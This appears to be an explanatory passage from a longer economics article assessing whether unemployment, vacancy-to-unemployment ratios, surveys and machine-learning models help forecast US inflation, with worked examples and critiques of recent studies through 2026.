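Inflation peaked at 9.0% in June 2022, according to *The Rise and Retreat of US Inflation* (Ball, Leigh and Mishra, 2025). The last column shows the V/U ratio, the number of job vacancies divided by the number of unemployed people. It averaged 0.6 from 1985 to 2019, and its peak of 2.0 was the highest since at least 1951. The latest ratio divides the 7.7 million vacancies in October 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October*, 2026) by the 6.9 million unemployed people in November (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026).

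### What unemployment implied in 2021

Unemployment averaged 8.1% in 2020. For that rate, the line that Staiger, Stock and Watson fitted to 1962–1995 data predicts a fall in inflation of 0.8 percentage points in 2021, but average CPI inflation rose from 1.2% to 4.7%. Unemployment averaged 5.4% in 2021, for which the line predicts a rise in inflation of 0.4 points in 2022. The actual rise was 3.3 points.

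In December 2020, Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection for the end of 2021 was 1.8% PCE inflation and 5.0% unemployment. Inflation turned out almost four points higher and unemployment about 0.8 points lower. With a Phillips curve slope of −0.44, knowing the correct unemployment rate would have raised the inflation forecast by less than 0.4 points.

Vacancies gave a stronger signal than unemployment did. By mid-2021 there was about one vacancy per unemployed person, the same as in 2018, even though unemployment was still close to 6%, compared with about 4% in 2018. But inflation had already reached 5% by then, so even this signal came late. Ball and colleagues attribute most of the rise in inflation up to June 2022 to large price increases in particular industries, above all energy, and their effects on other prices. In their account, the tight labor market became the main reason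 for high inflation only around the start of 2023.

### How vacancies and unemployment can part

Unemployment was the same in March 2022 as in December 2019, but there were almost twice as many vacancies per unemployed person. To see how this can happen, suppose that hiring depends on the numbers of vacancies and unemployed people and on how efficiently the labor market matches them:

*hires = matching efficiency × √(unemployed × vacancies)*

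This example is a simple case of the equation that *Phillips Meets Beveridge* (Barnichon and Shapiro, 2024) uses to explain the ratio of vacancies to unemployment (V/U). Suppose V/U is 1.0 and matching efficiency falls by a fifth, perhaps because the vacancies are in different industries from the jobseekers. If people keep losing jobs at the same rate, unemployment stays the same only if firms advertise enough extra vacancies to keep hiring as many people as before, which raises V/U to about 1.6. Each vacancy also takes 56% longer to fill, which makes hiring more expensive and gives firms a reason to raise prices. An equation containing only the unemployment rate would not capture any of these changes, because unemployment has stayed the same.

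If matching efficiency and the rate of job loss stay constant, however, V/U and unemployment contain the same information. The relationship between vacancies and unemployment, called the Beveridge curve, is usually close, with a correlation of −0.89 between the two rates from 1960 to 2023. V/U can improve a forecast only when the curve shifts, as it did in 2020, when there were more vacancies at every unemployment rate than before. Ball and colleagues suggest the curve shifted because workers needed to move between industries and more generous unemployment benefits reduced job search, but they say the causes are not entirely clear.

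### Forecasting with vacancies instead of unemployment

Barnichon and Shapiro tested whether V/U would have produced better forecasts. They predicted core PCE inflation one year ahead from recent inflation and one measure of slack at a time, estimating each equation on the latest ten years of data. Besides V/U and unemployment, they tried the output gap, labor's share of income, capacity utilization and several estimates of how hard it was for firms to fill vacancies.

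For 2005 to 2023, forecasts using the ratio of vacancies to unemployment (V/U) had a lower mean squared error than those using unemployment or any of the other traditional measures. Forecasts using the hiring-cost estimates were more accurate still, especially with the estimate that allowed for firms hiring people who already had jobs or were outside the labor force. V/U also outperformed the Congressional Budget Office's output and unemployment gaps, even though the office had calculated those gaps with hindsight.

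The measures differed little in forecast accuracy from 2005 to 2019. After the pandemic, forecasts using every measure became much worse, but those using V/U and hiring costs worsened least. Because a result that depended on one inflation surge would be weak evidence, Barnichon and Shapiro extended the test back to 1977. Over that longer period, the mean squared error was about 30% lower with V/U than with unemployment, equivalent to an RMSE about 16% lower. V/U also did better in a test covering 1929 to 1940, which used newspaper advertisements to measure vacancies.

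Their forecasting test has no univariate benchmark, so it can't show whether V/U improves on forecasts from past inflation alone. In Stock and Watson's results for core PCE inflation in 1993–2000, adding unemployment to the AR model raised its RMSE by 22%. If replacing unemployment with V/U had then cut the RMSE by 16%, it would still have been about 2% higher than the AR model's.

The comparison with unemployment also benefited from hindsight. Barnichon and Shapiro excluded temporary layoffs from the baseline unemployment rate to remove the 2020 spike, an adjustment that a forecaster would have had to think of at the time. They built their vacancy series by joining newspaper and online job advertising data, because official vacancy figures start only in 2001.

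Evidence from 17 metropolitan areas makes it less likely that V/U did well only because it happened to rise with national inflation. Using data for 1982 to 2022, Barnichon and Shapiro compared areas in the same quarter, which removes national influences such as oil prices and monetary policy. A typical movement in V/U had about a 30% larger effect on later inflation than a typical movement in unemployment, and V/U added information even when the equation included unemployment. This supports a real link between hiring difficulties and inflation, but this comparison did not test forecasts.

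### Why economists expected a painful retreat

In 2022 Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prachi Mishra built an inflation equation around V/U. Their measure of core inflation was the median CPI, and their equation was

*core inflation = expected inflation + effect of V/U + effect of headline shocks*

Expected inflation is professional forecasters' average forecast for the next ten years. Headline shocks are the difference between overall and core inflation, caused by large price changes in industries such as energy and cars. The equation averages V/U and the shocks over the past twelve months, and the effect of each can be nonlinear. The table, calculated from the coefficients in the 2025 update, shows how far V/U alone puts core inflation above expected inflation.

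| Average V/U over the past year | Estimated on data to September 2022 | Estimated on data to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

V/U had to fall a long way for inflation to return to the Fed's target. If the Beveridge curve stayed in its new position, much of that fall had to come from higher unemployment. In the simple hiring equation above, reducing V/U from 1.8 to 0.6 along a fixed curve raises unemployment from 3.7% to 6.4%.

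In their 2022 paper, Ball and colleagues used the Fed's June 2022 projection that unemployment would reach only 4.1% by the end of 2024. They found that inflation would then return close to target only under their most optimistic assumptions, according to Employ America's early 2023 account. If the curve did not shift back, their equation implied that lowering inflation that far would take two years of 7.5% unemployment, even with expected inflation back at 2.2%. The economist Jason Furman, writing about the paper in the *Wall Street Journal*, said that reducing inflation might take two years of 6.5% unemployment.

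The curve did shift back. Vacancies fell steeply and V/U dropped to 1.1 by February 2025, while unemployment stayed at or below 4.2%. Core inflation was 3.5% in March 2025. Ball and colleagues estimated their equation only on data to September 2022, but given the later values of its inputs, it implied 3.1%. They concluded that the same factors explained inflation's rise and fall, and that this made their approach more credible.

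Employ America had looked at the first months of the same period and reached a very different conclusion. With the actual inputs, the equation implied core inflation at an annual rate of around 7.5% in late 2022, but the monthly figures for October to December were 6.5%, 5.6% and 4.6%. In an August 2023 follow-up, Employ America found that the equation's predictions were more than 1.5 percentage points too high in six of the ten months after September 2022. One reason was that the equation uses a twelve-month average of V/U. That average was about the same in July 2023 as a year earlier, so the equation still implied strong pressure from the labor market.

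The two assessments are compatible because the equation's predictions adjusted too slowly as inflation retreated but were nearly right once V/U had fallen. For someone forecasting a year ahead in September 2022, the large early errors matter more than the small error in March 2025.

Data revisions also make the equation look better in retrospect. New seasonal adjustments reduced average core inflation for June to September 2022 from 8.3% to 7.6%. The curve estimated from the original figures was steeper at high V/U and predicted more inflation in late 2022 and 2023. Ball and colleagues report that the revisions changed the curve more than two and a half years of new data did.

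Most of the forecasting difficulty was in predicting the equation's inputs. The equation estimated on data through September 2022 gives core inflation of 6.9% when the ratio of vacancies to unemployment (V/U) is 1.8 and expected inflation is 2.9%, but 2.8% when V/U is 1.1 and expected inflation is 2.3%. Even a forecaster who trusted the equation completely had to foresee that vacancies would fall without much extra unemployment, and many of the economists who expected a painful fall in inflation assumed this would not happen.

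A forecast of wages by Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers failed for a different reason. In 2022 they predicted that wage growth would keep rising for the rest of the year, even if V/U fell to 1 and CPI inflation to 4.5% by December. V/U averaged 1.84 in the second half of the year and inflation was still about 6.5% in December, yet wage growth fell. Employ America attributes the error to the forecast's measure of expected inflation, a weighted average of inflation over the past three years. As the low inflation of 2019 and 2020 dropped out of the average and the high inflation of 2022 entered it, the equation was almost bound to predict faster wage growth.

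None of these comparisons includes a univariate forecast, and past inflation predicted future inflation very poorly in these years. In June 2022, the naive forecast for the following year was about 9%, and actual inflation was about 3%. A Phillips curve could have missed the retreat by several points and still have been more accurate. The errors show that the equations were unreliable, but not that including unemployment or vacancies made the forecasts worse.

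### A curve that steepens when workers are scarce

Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson proposed in 2023 that the Phillips curve has two straight sections, which meet where the ratio of vacancies to unemployed people (V/U) equals 1. In their explanation, firms can hire without raising pay much when V/U is below 1, and wages fall only slowly because workers resist cuts. When V/U rises above 1, firms have to outbid one another for new workers, whose pay can rise much faster than average wages. An expanding firm has to pay this higher rate, so its prices depend more on that rate than on what it pays existing staff. Supply shocks also raise inflation more in a tight labor market.

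Phillips had already drawn his 1958 curve as steepening, and Dotsey and colleagues had found that letting the slope change with the unemployment gap made forecasts worse. After 2020, there were more observations from a very tight labor market. In data from 1985 to early 2021, V/U had been above 1 only briefly, in the two years before the pandemic, and never near 2. Those data could not have shown how steep the upper section of the curve was, and an equation fitted to them could easily have missed the bend.

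Benigno and Eggertsson finished the model in February 2023, when inflation was still high, and Benigno reports on his Substack, pierpa612, that it also fits the subsequent fall. This is better evidence for the model than a good fit to the surge alone. However, his breakdown of inflation uses the actual values of V/U, supply shocks and expected inflation, so it is an explanation after the fact rather than a forecast.

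Benigno also uses small movements in V/U to explain some changes in inflation. V/U fell to 1.08 in the third quarter of 2024 and then rose to 1.12, and he cites this rise as the reason inflation picked up at the end of the year. But in Ball and colleagues' updated equation, a rise of 0.04 from that level adds only about 0.06 percentage points to core inflation, even if it lasts a full year.

A test on metropolitan areas, *The Bones and Shapes of the Phillips Curve* (Jiang, 2025), did not establish that the curve bends. It used prices from 2001 to mid-2024 for goods and services sold mainly to local customers. To separate the labor market's effect on prices from the reverse effect, Jiang predicted local labor market conditions from national changes in the industries on which each area depended. One more unemployed person per vacancy lowered inflation by 0.75 percentage points where there were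 fewer vacancies than unemployed people, and by 1.01 points where there were more.

The difference of about 0.25 points has a standard error of 0.59, so the true effect could be more than a point stronger in tight markets, or weaker. Jiang notes that tight markets were a small part of the sample and that a sharp threshold at exactly 1 may be too simple.

Even the point estimates do not support a curve that steepens as V/U rises. An increase in V/U from 0.5 to 1 lowers U/V from 2 to 1, which raises inflation by 0.75 points at the first slope. An increase from 1 to 2 is twice as large, but it lowers U/V only from 1 to 0.5, which raises inflation by about 0.5 points at the second slope. The national data do suggest a steep curve at high V/U, but nearly all the relevant observations come from 2021 to 2023, when supply shocks were also unusually large.

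### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, with inflation well below its peak, the Fed policymakers' median projection was that core PCE inflation would fall to 2.5% by the end of 2025, with unemployment at 4.3%. Core inflation was instead about 3%, and unemployment was about 4.5%. The extra slack should have made inflation lower than projected, so it cannot explain the error. New tariffs are a more plausible cause because, like other supply shocks, they can raise inflation and unemployment together. Ball and colleagues had warned in May 2025 that tariffs could push up inflation. In their equation, such increases spread to core inflation, but price falls do not.

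The errors for 2026 look different. The table compares the policymakers' median projections for the fourth quarter, made in December 2025, with the latest figures. The inflation rates for October come from Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

| Measure | Projection for late 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| PCE inflation | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Core PCE inflation | 2.5% | 3.3% |
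| Unemployment rate | 4.4% | 4.0% |

This time unemployment was lower than projected and inflation was higher, as a Phillips curve would predict. But the effect is too small to explain most of the error in core inflation, which was 0.8 points. With a slope of −0.44, the extra 0.4 points of employment pressure would add less than 0.2 points to inflation. The estimate based on V/U is similar. V/U rose from about 0.9 in late 2025 to 1.1, which in Ball and colleagues' updated equation eventually adds about a quarter of a point to core inflation. Slack might therefore account for a quarter to a third of the error, and probably less by October, because the equation uses the average of V/U over a year.

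Energy prices explain more of the error in overall inflation. The projection was 1.4 points too low for overall inflation and 0.8 points too low for core inflation, so food and energy directly account for the other 0.6 points. Cameron attributes the 0.6% jump in consumer prices in September 2026 to fuel. Higher energy prices also raise other firms' costs, but in Ball and colleagues' equation this effect is small unless the shock is large. A headline shock of half a point adds about 0.05 points to core inflation, while a shock of 3.7 points, the peak in 2022, adds about 3 points.

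That leaves roughly half a point or more of the core error unexplained by slack or energy. Tariffs may account for much of it, but its size is uncertain because it comes from subtracting two rough estimates. According to Xinhua, some policymakers regard the effects of tariffs and supply shocks as temporary, while others fear that price increases have begun to spread through the economy.

Private forecasters also underestimated inflation over very short horizons. Economists expected core PCE inflation of 3.2% for October, and the consensus forecast for that month's rise in the CPI was 0.3%, while the actual rise was 0.4%. Misses this small are routine. They are weak evidence on whether slack helps predict inflation a year ahead, because forecasters already know most of a twelve-month rate when its last month begins.

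The labor market is hard to interpret at the end of 2026. The number of unemployed people fell by 0.9 million in the year to November, but the labor force shrank by 1 million (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*), so the number of people with jobs hardly changed. Employers posted more vacancies in October, yet fewer workers quit (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). Hourly wages rose by only 3% over the year, less than prices. Unemployment and V/U both suggest a tighter labor market than a year earlier, but firms do not appear to be bidding up pay as they did in 2022.

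## Surveys, estimated slack and machine learning as alternatives to the simple equation

An equation that measures slack only by unemployment leaves out other signs of how tight the labor market is, such as the slow wage growth of late 2026. Professional forecasters can take these signs into account, and economists have built models that combine many indicators or let the indicators' effects vary with circumstances. Some of these alternatives forecast better than the simple equation, but unemployment may contribute little to their accuracy.

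### Asking people

Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007), in *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?*, compared 30 models with three surveys. The Survey of Professional Forecasters draws its participants mainly from business, the older Livingston survey questions economists, and the University of Michigan's survey questions households. Each method forecast American inflation over the following year, from late 1985 to 2002. The benchmark was an ARMA model, which predicts inflation from its latest value and the latest forecast error. The table gives RMSEs relative to the ARMA model's.

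| Forecast | CPI | Core CPI | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Livingston survey | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| Michigan household survey | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Naive forecast | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Past inflation and unemployment | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Past inflation and GDP growth | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.05 |

For the CPI, the professionals' RMSE was about 0.9 percentage points and the unemployment equation's was about 1.2. The professionals had less information in some respects, because they answered in the middle of the quarter, before the latest price data came out, while the models used revised data for the whole quarter.

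The surveys did poorly on PCE inflation, but their respondents were forecasting the CPI, which rose about half a percentage point a year faster. After a correction for bias, the RMSE of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for PCE inflation was 2% below the benchmark's.

Professional forecasters know the unemployment rate, and many of them probably use Phillips curves, so unemployment may partly explain their success. Ang and colleagues combined the professional survey with the best model of each type, using weights based on past accuracy. For the CPI, the survey's weight was about 0.8 throughout, and the Phillips curve's was very small by the end, so the Phillips curve added little useful information to the survey. For PCE inflation, the Phillips curve's weight was larger, between 0.2 and 0.6.

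The households' success is harder to attribute to the Phillips curve, since few households estimate a NAIRU. Their CPI forecasts were more accurate than the naive forecast, so households were not simply repeating last year's inflation rate either.

### Why judgment sometimes works better

A forecaster can respond to a change in the economy before it has much effect on a model's coefficients. In a model estimated on forty years of data, two years of unusually low inflation make up only a twentieth of the sample, but a forecaster who believes the central bank has changed its policy can lower the inflation forecast immediately.

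If this explains the surveys' advantage, models that discard old data should catch up. Ang and colleagues re-estimated their models using only the latest ten years of data. For core CPI inflation in 1995–2002, the best Phillips curve's relative RMSE fell from 0.77 to 0.56, equal to the Livingston survey's. However, no one could have identified that model in advance. Over the longer period from 1985, the surveys remained clearly more accurate for both the CPI and core CPI.

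Survey forecasters have not always recognized new trends quickly. From 1960 to 1985, the Livingston survey's RMSE was 5% higher than the ARMA model's, and its participants failed to foresee the accelerations in inflation of the late 1960s and the 1970s. Their advantage came after inflation had settled down.

Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright ran a larger comparison in their 2013 handbook chapter *Forecasting Inflation*, testing 17 types of forecast, including Phillips curves and an average over models with 77 different predictors. According to *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, only two surveys of professionals and the Fed staff's forecasts, all of which involved human judgment, reliably beat a univariate benchmark. But the surveys' RMSEs were less than 20% below the benchmark's at horizons of up to a year, and the Fed staff's forecasts had only matched the naive forecast in Atkeson and Ohanian's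 test for 1984–1996.

Faust and Wright also found that a simple rule was almost as accurate as the surveys. It starts from the survey's estimate of inflation in the current quarter and moves gradually to the survey's long-run forecast. Suppose those figures are 4% and 2%, and the rule closes half the remaining gap each quarter. It then predicts 3%, 2.5%, 2.25% and 2.1% for the next four quarters. The rule does not include unemployment, although respondents may have considered it when they made the two estimates. Most of the surveys' advantage therefore seems to come from good estimates of where inflation is now and where it will settle.

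That advantage is small when inflation moves far from its expected long-run rate or stays above it for years. The Fed policymakers' projection for 2021 was almost four points too low, though the naive forecast was even lower because PCE inflation had been just over 1% in 2020. The naive forecast was more accurate for core PCE inflation in 2025 and 2026. Core inflation was about 2.8% in late 2024 and 3% in late 2025, so the naive forecast missed by roughly 0.2 points for 2025 and, judging by October's figure, 0.3 points for 2026. The policymakers missed by 0.5 and 0.8 points. Both their projections assumed inflation would move toward the 2% target faster than it did.

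### Inferring price pressure from many indicators

Another approach keeps the Phillips curve but treats slack as something that economists can't observe directly. In *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, Daniil Bargman, Francesca Medda and Akash Sedai Sharma assume that a single hidden force, which they call price pressure, drives inflation. Unemployment, output, oil prices and other indicators are all imperfect measures of it. Their model has two parts:

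*price pressure = w₁ × indicator 1 + w₂ × indicator 2 + …*

*change in inflation = c + b₁ × last quarter's pressure + … + b₈ × pressure eight quarters ago + error*

The computer starts with a guess for the weights *w* and estimates the *b* coefficients by regression. It then holds those coefficients fixed, estimates better weights, and repeats the two steps until the weights and coefficients stop changing. This method finds the weights that best predict inflation, whereas Stock and Watson chose the weights in their activity index to best summarize the indicators.

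The model requires every indicator to affect inflation with the same timing. If pressure has its largest effect after three quarters, then so do unemployment and oil prices. This is a strong assumption, but it leaves fewer coefficients to estimate, which reduces estimation error. With three indicators and eight lags, an ordinary regression has 25 coefficients and this model has 12, plus one for predicting future pressure.

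Bargman and colleagues tested the idea on 3,968 sets of indicators. Each set contained one measure of activity or slack and some combination of other variables, such as expected inflation, oil prices, financial conditions and the Fed's interest rate. Unemployment was one of eight activity measures, so about one set in eight included it. They forecast core PCE inflation up to eight quarters ahead, beginning in 1999 for the first models and ending in 2025. Where archives existed, they used the figures available at the time of each forecast.

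They compared each latent variable model with a traditional Phillips curve built from the same indicators and with seven univariate models, including the IMA model that had beaten the Phillips curve in Dotsey and colleagues' tests. The table shows how often each kind of Phillips curve was more accurate than all seven univariate models.

| Quarters ahead | Latent variable model | Traditional model |
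|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 2% |
| 7 | 27% | 0% |
| 8 | 45% | 4% |

The latent variable models were clearly better than the traditional ones at these horizons, although the traditional ones did better one or two quarters ahead. Even at eight quarters, however, a forecaster who picked a set of indicators at random would more often than not have done better with one of the univariate models. The 45% figure also fell to 24% in a version that treated the errors differently.

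The gains were also small. No model improved on the IMA benchmark significantly at the 5% level, and under 3% of the sets reduced the mean squared error by at least 10% (about 5% in RMSE). All the sets were tested on the same inflation history, so thousands of them provide much less evidence than thousands of independent tests would.

Unemployment did comparatively well among the indicators. For forecasts six to eight quarters ahead, sets of indicators that included the unemployment gap or an output gap tended to be among the most accurate. But no indicator helped at every horizon. The most accurate models all performed reasonably well during the 2021–2023 inflation surge, but their performance in other years was uneven.

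*A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (2022), by Philippe Goulet Coulombe, uses a neural network to estimate both slack and its effect on inflation. A neural network is a flexible formula with many adjustable weights, and its internal calculations are usually hard to interpret. Goulet Coulombe divided the indicators into groups, such as real activity and expected inflation, and gave each group its own part of the network. Each part produces one component, and the components add up to the inflation forecast. The component from the activity group plays the role of the output gap in an ordinary Phillips curve.

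The network captured the upswing in inflation in 2021 and attributed it to a large positive output gap that had opened in late 2020, when unemployment was still well above its pre-pandemic level. Goulet Coulombe argues that traditional Phillips curves understate how much real activity contributes to inflation. But the network's estimate of the gap relied mainly on signs of tightness other than GDP and unemployment. The result supports the idea that slack matters, but it also gives forecasters a reason to look beyond the unemployment rate. Goulet Coulombe published the first version of the paper in early 2022, when inflation had already surged, so the network's success in 2021 is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand would have been.

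### Machine learning with real-time data

Agyekum and Obese (2026), in *Forecasting in the Fog*, test more directly whether unemployment helps predict inflation. They forecast the twelve-month CPI inflation rate three, six and twelve months ahead, using data as published at the time. Their Phillips curve adds the unemployment gap to an AR model with one lag. The gap is unemployment minus its average over the previous five years.

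They also tried several machine-learning methods, using nine predictors. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation was above 4%, and predicts the average outcome in the matching group. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree corrects part of the remaining error. The table shows RMSEs in percentage points.

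| Model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change in inflation | 0.81 | 1.29 | 2.14 |
| AR model | 0.83 | 1.38 | 2.01 |
| Phillips curve | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| Random forest | 0.92 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.30 |

Adding the unemployment gap to the AR model raised the RMSE by 1% at three months and 2% at six months, but lowered it by 4% at twelve months, a small improvement at the horizon that matters most to central banks. Agyekum and Obese did not test whether that improvement was statistically significant, and errors from the inflation surge dominate the averages.

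The test may also be shorter than reported. Agyekum and Obese report 208 three-month forecasts starting in February 2007. But their rules require 84 months of data before a month can enter the data set, and then 60 months of training before the first forecast. Their data begin in January 2000, so forecasting could start only in about 2012. Subtracting the 60 training months from 208 leaves 148, which matches the "roughly 150" steps they mention elsewhere. If the forecasts did start in 2012, the test omits the Great Recession and covers only about twelve years.

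Gradient boosting's results look far better, but they call for more caution. Its RMSE rose by only 4% between three and six months, while the no-change forecast's rose by 60%. One possible reason is that the training data included outcomes not yet known at the time of the forecast. For example, when a model in June 2021 forecasts inflation for June 2022, the newest example with a known outcome begins in June 2020. If the example for May 2021 stays in the training data, the model also trains on inflation of about 8.5% for May 2022, only one month before the target month.

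Agyekum and Obese write that each model used only the training observations available at the time, but they do not say that they removed examples whose outcomes were not yet known. Keeping those examples would leak future information into the training data. The pattern of errors is consistent with such a leak but does not prove it. A leak would help gradient boosting much more than the AR model or the Phillips curve, which have too few coefficients to fit individual months closely. The comparison between the AR model and the Phillips curve is therefore probably reliable.

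Even at face value, the evidence for machine learning is weak. In twelve comparisons with the Phillips curve, only gradient boosting at six months differed significantly at the 10% level (p = 0.097). Twelve tests of equally accurate methods would produce about one such result by chance. At twelve months, gradient boosting's RMSE was a third lower than the Phillips curve's, but the difference was still not significant. The test can establish little because one surge dominates it.

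Tree-based models also have a weakness when inflation reaches new highs. Because a random forest averages past outcomes, it can't predict a rate above the highest in its training data. Three months before inflation peaked at 9.0%, the random forest predicted 7.3%, the Phillips curve 8.2% and the no-change forecast 8.6%.

### Unemployment or past inflation?

To measure how much each predictor affected the random forest's forecasts, Agyekum and Obese calculated Shapley values. A predictor's Shapley value is how much it moves a forecast, averaged over every order in which the predictors could enter the model. For the three-month forecasts with real-time data, the current CPI inflation rate moved the forecast by an average of 0.83 percentage points and payroll growth by 0.33 points. The unemployment rate moved it by 0.11 points, and the unemployment gap had the smallest effect of the nine predictors,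 at 0.02 points.

Past inflation clearly mattered most. The low figure for the unemployment gap is less conclusive, because measured influence is split among predictors that carry similar information, and payroll growth, GDP growth and both unemployment measures all reflect the strength of the economy. The forest used information about economic activity, but little of it came from unemployment. A predictor can also strongly influence a forecast without improving it, and the forest's three-month forecasts were 10% less accurate than those of the AR model, which used only past inflation.

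Agyekum and Obese instead emphasize that PCE inflation moved the forecast by only 0.04 points with real-time data but by 0.78 points with revised data. They conclude that its apparent importance was largely a product of hindsight. But they report revisions to PCE inflation of up to 11.1 percentage points, which can't be genuine. PCE inflation never rose much above 7% in these years, so a revision that large would mean the first published figure was −4% or lower.

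A change in the index's base year is a more likely explanation. BEA periodically rescales the PCE index so that a more recent year equals 100. Suppose the index was 120 a year ago and would now be 123, so inflation is 2.5%. If BEA has since divided the whole series by 1.06, the newly published figure is 116. Comparing it with the old 120 gives inflation of −3.3%, and a later calculation from consistent figures looks like an upward revision of almost six points. Moving real GDP to a later year's prices usually raises its level, which would produce false downward revisions to growth. The average reported revisions are +1.4 points for PCE inflation and −1.8 points for GDP growth, which match these signs.

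If so, the forest may have ignored real-time PCE inflation because the variable contained calculation errors. These errors would also have worsened the real-time forecasts of every model that used all nine predictors, but not those of the AR model or the simple Phillips curve, which use only the CPI and unemployment.

Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta (2025) report much larger gains from machine learning in *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India*. They used the output gap instead of unemployment and added exchange rates, oil prices and rainfall, which affects food prices. They tested their models on the 24 quarters up to early 2023. Their random forest had an RMSE of 0.89 percentage points four quarters ahead, about half the 1.80 of an AR model with four lags.

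The output gap can't explain why the forest's error was half the AR model's, because it contributed so little to the forest's predictions. By Pratap and colleagues' measure, expected inflation accounted for 15.9% of the predictions, past inflation for 7.5% and the output gap for 0.4%, while most of the rest was the average inflation rate. They measured expected inflation by estimating the trend in inflation. The forest did capture the rise in inflation when output is above its trend, whereas a linear regression on the same data gave the effect the wrong sign.

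The flexible method does not seem to explain it either. A random forest that apparently used only past inflation had an RMSE of 1.81 four quarters ahead, practically the same as the AR model's. The RMSE of the forest with all the predictors fell from 1.06 one quarter ahead to 0.89 four quarters ahead, while the AR model's almost doubled. Forecasts normally get worse further into the future, so the forest's longer forecasts may have used later values of inflation or its trend. This is less likely to be a problem one quarter ahead, where a forecast of no change was more accurate than the forest, with an RMSE of 0.94.

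## Why a real link can fail to improve forecasts

As the Indian random forest illustrates, slack can affect inflation without being much help to a forecaster.

Economists have four main explanations for why a real link between unemployment and inflation can fail to improve forecasts. Central banks may act on the link so effectively that it disappears from the data. Long-run inflation expectations may have stopped moving with unemployment. The effect of slack may be too small compared with everything else that moves inflation, or it may change before anyone can estimate it. These explanations overlap, but they fit different episodes.

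### How a central bank can hide the curve

McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, start from a Phillips curve that really exists and show why the data may not reveal it. With inflation measured as a deviation from the central bank's target, the curve is

*inflation = k × output gap + supply shock*

The output gap is positive when output is above potential, so *k* is positive. The central bank controls the gap through interest rates and dislikes both off-target inflation and a gap in either direction. It therefore chooses the gap that minimizes

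*inflation² + L × gap²*

where *L* measures how much it cares about the gap. At the minimum, a tiny change in the gap leaves the total unchanged. Raising the gap slightly changes the inflation term at a rate of 2*k* × inflation and the gap term at a rate of 2*L* × gap. These must add up to zero, which gives

*gap = −(k/L) × inflation*

Every observation lies on this line, which slopes the wrong way. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and *L* is 0.25. After a supply shock of +1 point, the bank reduces the gap to −1, and inflation is 0.5 points above target. After a shock of −1 point, the gap is +1 and inflation is 0.5 points below target. An economist who plots these points will estimate a slope of −0.5, although the true slope is +0.5. Changes in demand don't show up in the data because the bank offsets them completely.

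Real central banks make mistakes, and these help reveal the curve. If the bank accidentally lets the gap rise by one point, inflation rises by 0.5 points, as the true curve implies. When accidental movements in the gap are as large as deliberate ones, their effects on the estimated slope cancel out, and the estimate is zero.

If low unemployment would raise next year's inflation by half a point, a central bank that sees this coming can raise interest rates enough to prevent it. Unemployment then doesn't help predict inflation, even though the bank is controlling inflation by changing unemployment. Forecasts would also be poor if the Phillips curve were flat, so a poor forecasting record isn't evidence for or against monetary policy's ability to affect inflation through unemployment.

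Monetary policy usually takes a year or more to affect inflation, so it should hide more of the link between unemployment and inflation in two-year forecasts than in one-year forecasts. In Stock and Watson's tests, the unemployment model did deteriorate more at two years, although an outdated slope could also have caused this.

This explanation fits the long period of steady inflation from the early 1990s better than the years after 2008. The Fed's interest rate was close to zero from late 2008 to late 2015, so the Fed could not fully offset the slump. Unemployment stayed high for years, which should have made the curve easier to detect, but inflation stopped falling.

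### Comparing states to remove national influences

The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a slump in a single state. *The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates the slope from differences between states. When oil prices fell in the mid-1980s, for example, Texas went into recession while unemployment kept falling in most other states. If restaurant prices then rose more slowly in Texas than in Illinois, national monetary policy could not explain the difference.

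Long-run inflation expectations could not explain it either, because they depend on the Fed and should be about the same in both states. In the model that Hazell and colleagues use, firms set prices with future inflation in mind, which leads to

*inflation = long-run expected inflation + b × (unemployment − its long-run level) + supply shocks*

A one-point fall in long-run expected inflation lowers inflation by a full point, even if unemployment doesn't change. Suppose the slope *b* is −0.3, unemployment rises by four points, and long-run expected inflation falls by two points because people see that the central bank is serious about inflation. Inflation falls by 3.2 points. A regression that leaves out expectations attributes the whole fall to unemployment and estimates the slope at −0.8.

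Hazell and colleagues made the comparison using state price indexes for 1978 to 2018, which they built from the individual prices that BLS collects for the CPI. They used only goods and services sold locally, because firms often set the prices of other goods nationally. The table shows the estimated effect of one extra point of unemployment on inflation over the following year.

| Source of the estimate | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
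|---|---|---|
| All movements over time, including national ones | −0.45 | −0.01 |
| Differences between states in the same quarter | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| Differences due to national demand for each state's industries | −0.42 | −0.33 |

The slope almost disappears after 1990 when the estimates include national movements, but it changes much less when they rely only on differences between states. Hazell and colleagues also estimated the effect of current unemployment separately from the effect of expected future unemployment. The effect of current unemployment alone is much smaller because high unemployment usually lasts, and it fell only from 0.0107 to 0.0050.

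In an earlier version of their 2022 paper, Hazell, Herreño and colleagues conclude that the Phillips curve was already fairly flat in the early 1980s. By their estimates, the five-point rise in unemployment from 1979 to 1982 lowered inflation by only about two points. Core CPI inflation fell from 10% in 1981 to 4% in 1986, and they attribute about two-thirds of the fall to a four-point drop in long-run inflation expectations. In the published version, they again find a small slope that has declined only modestly since the 1980s.

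### Anchored expectations and the forecasting record

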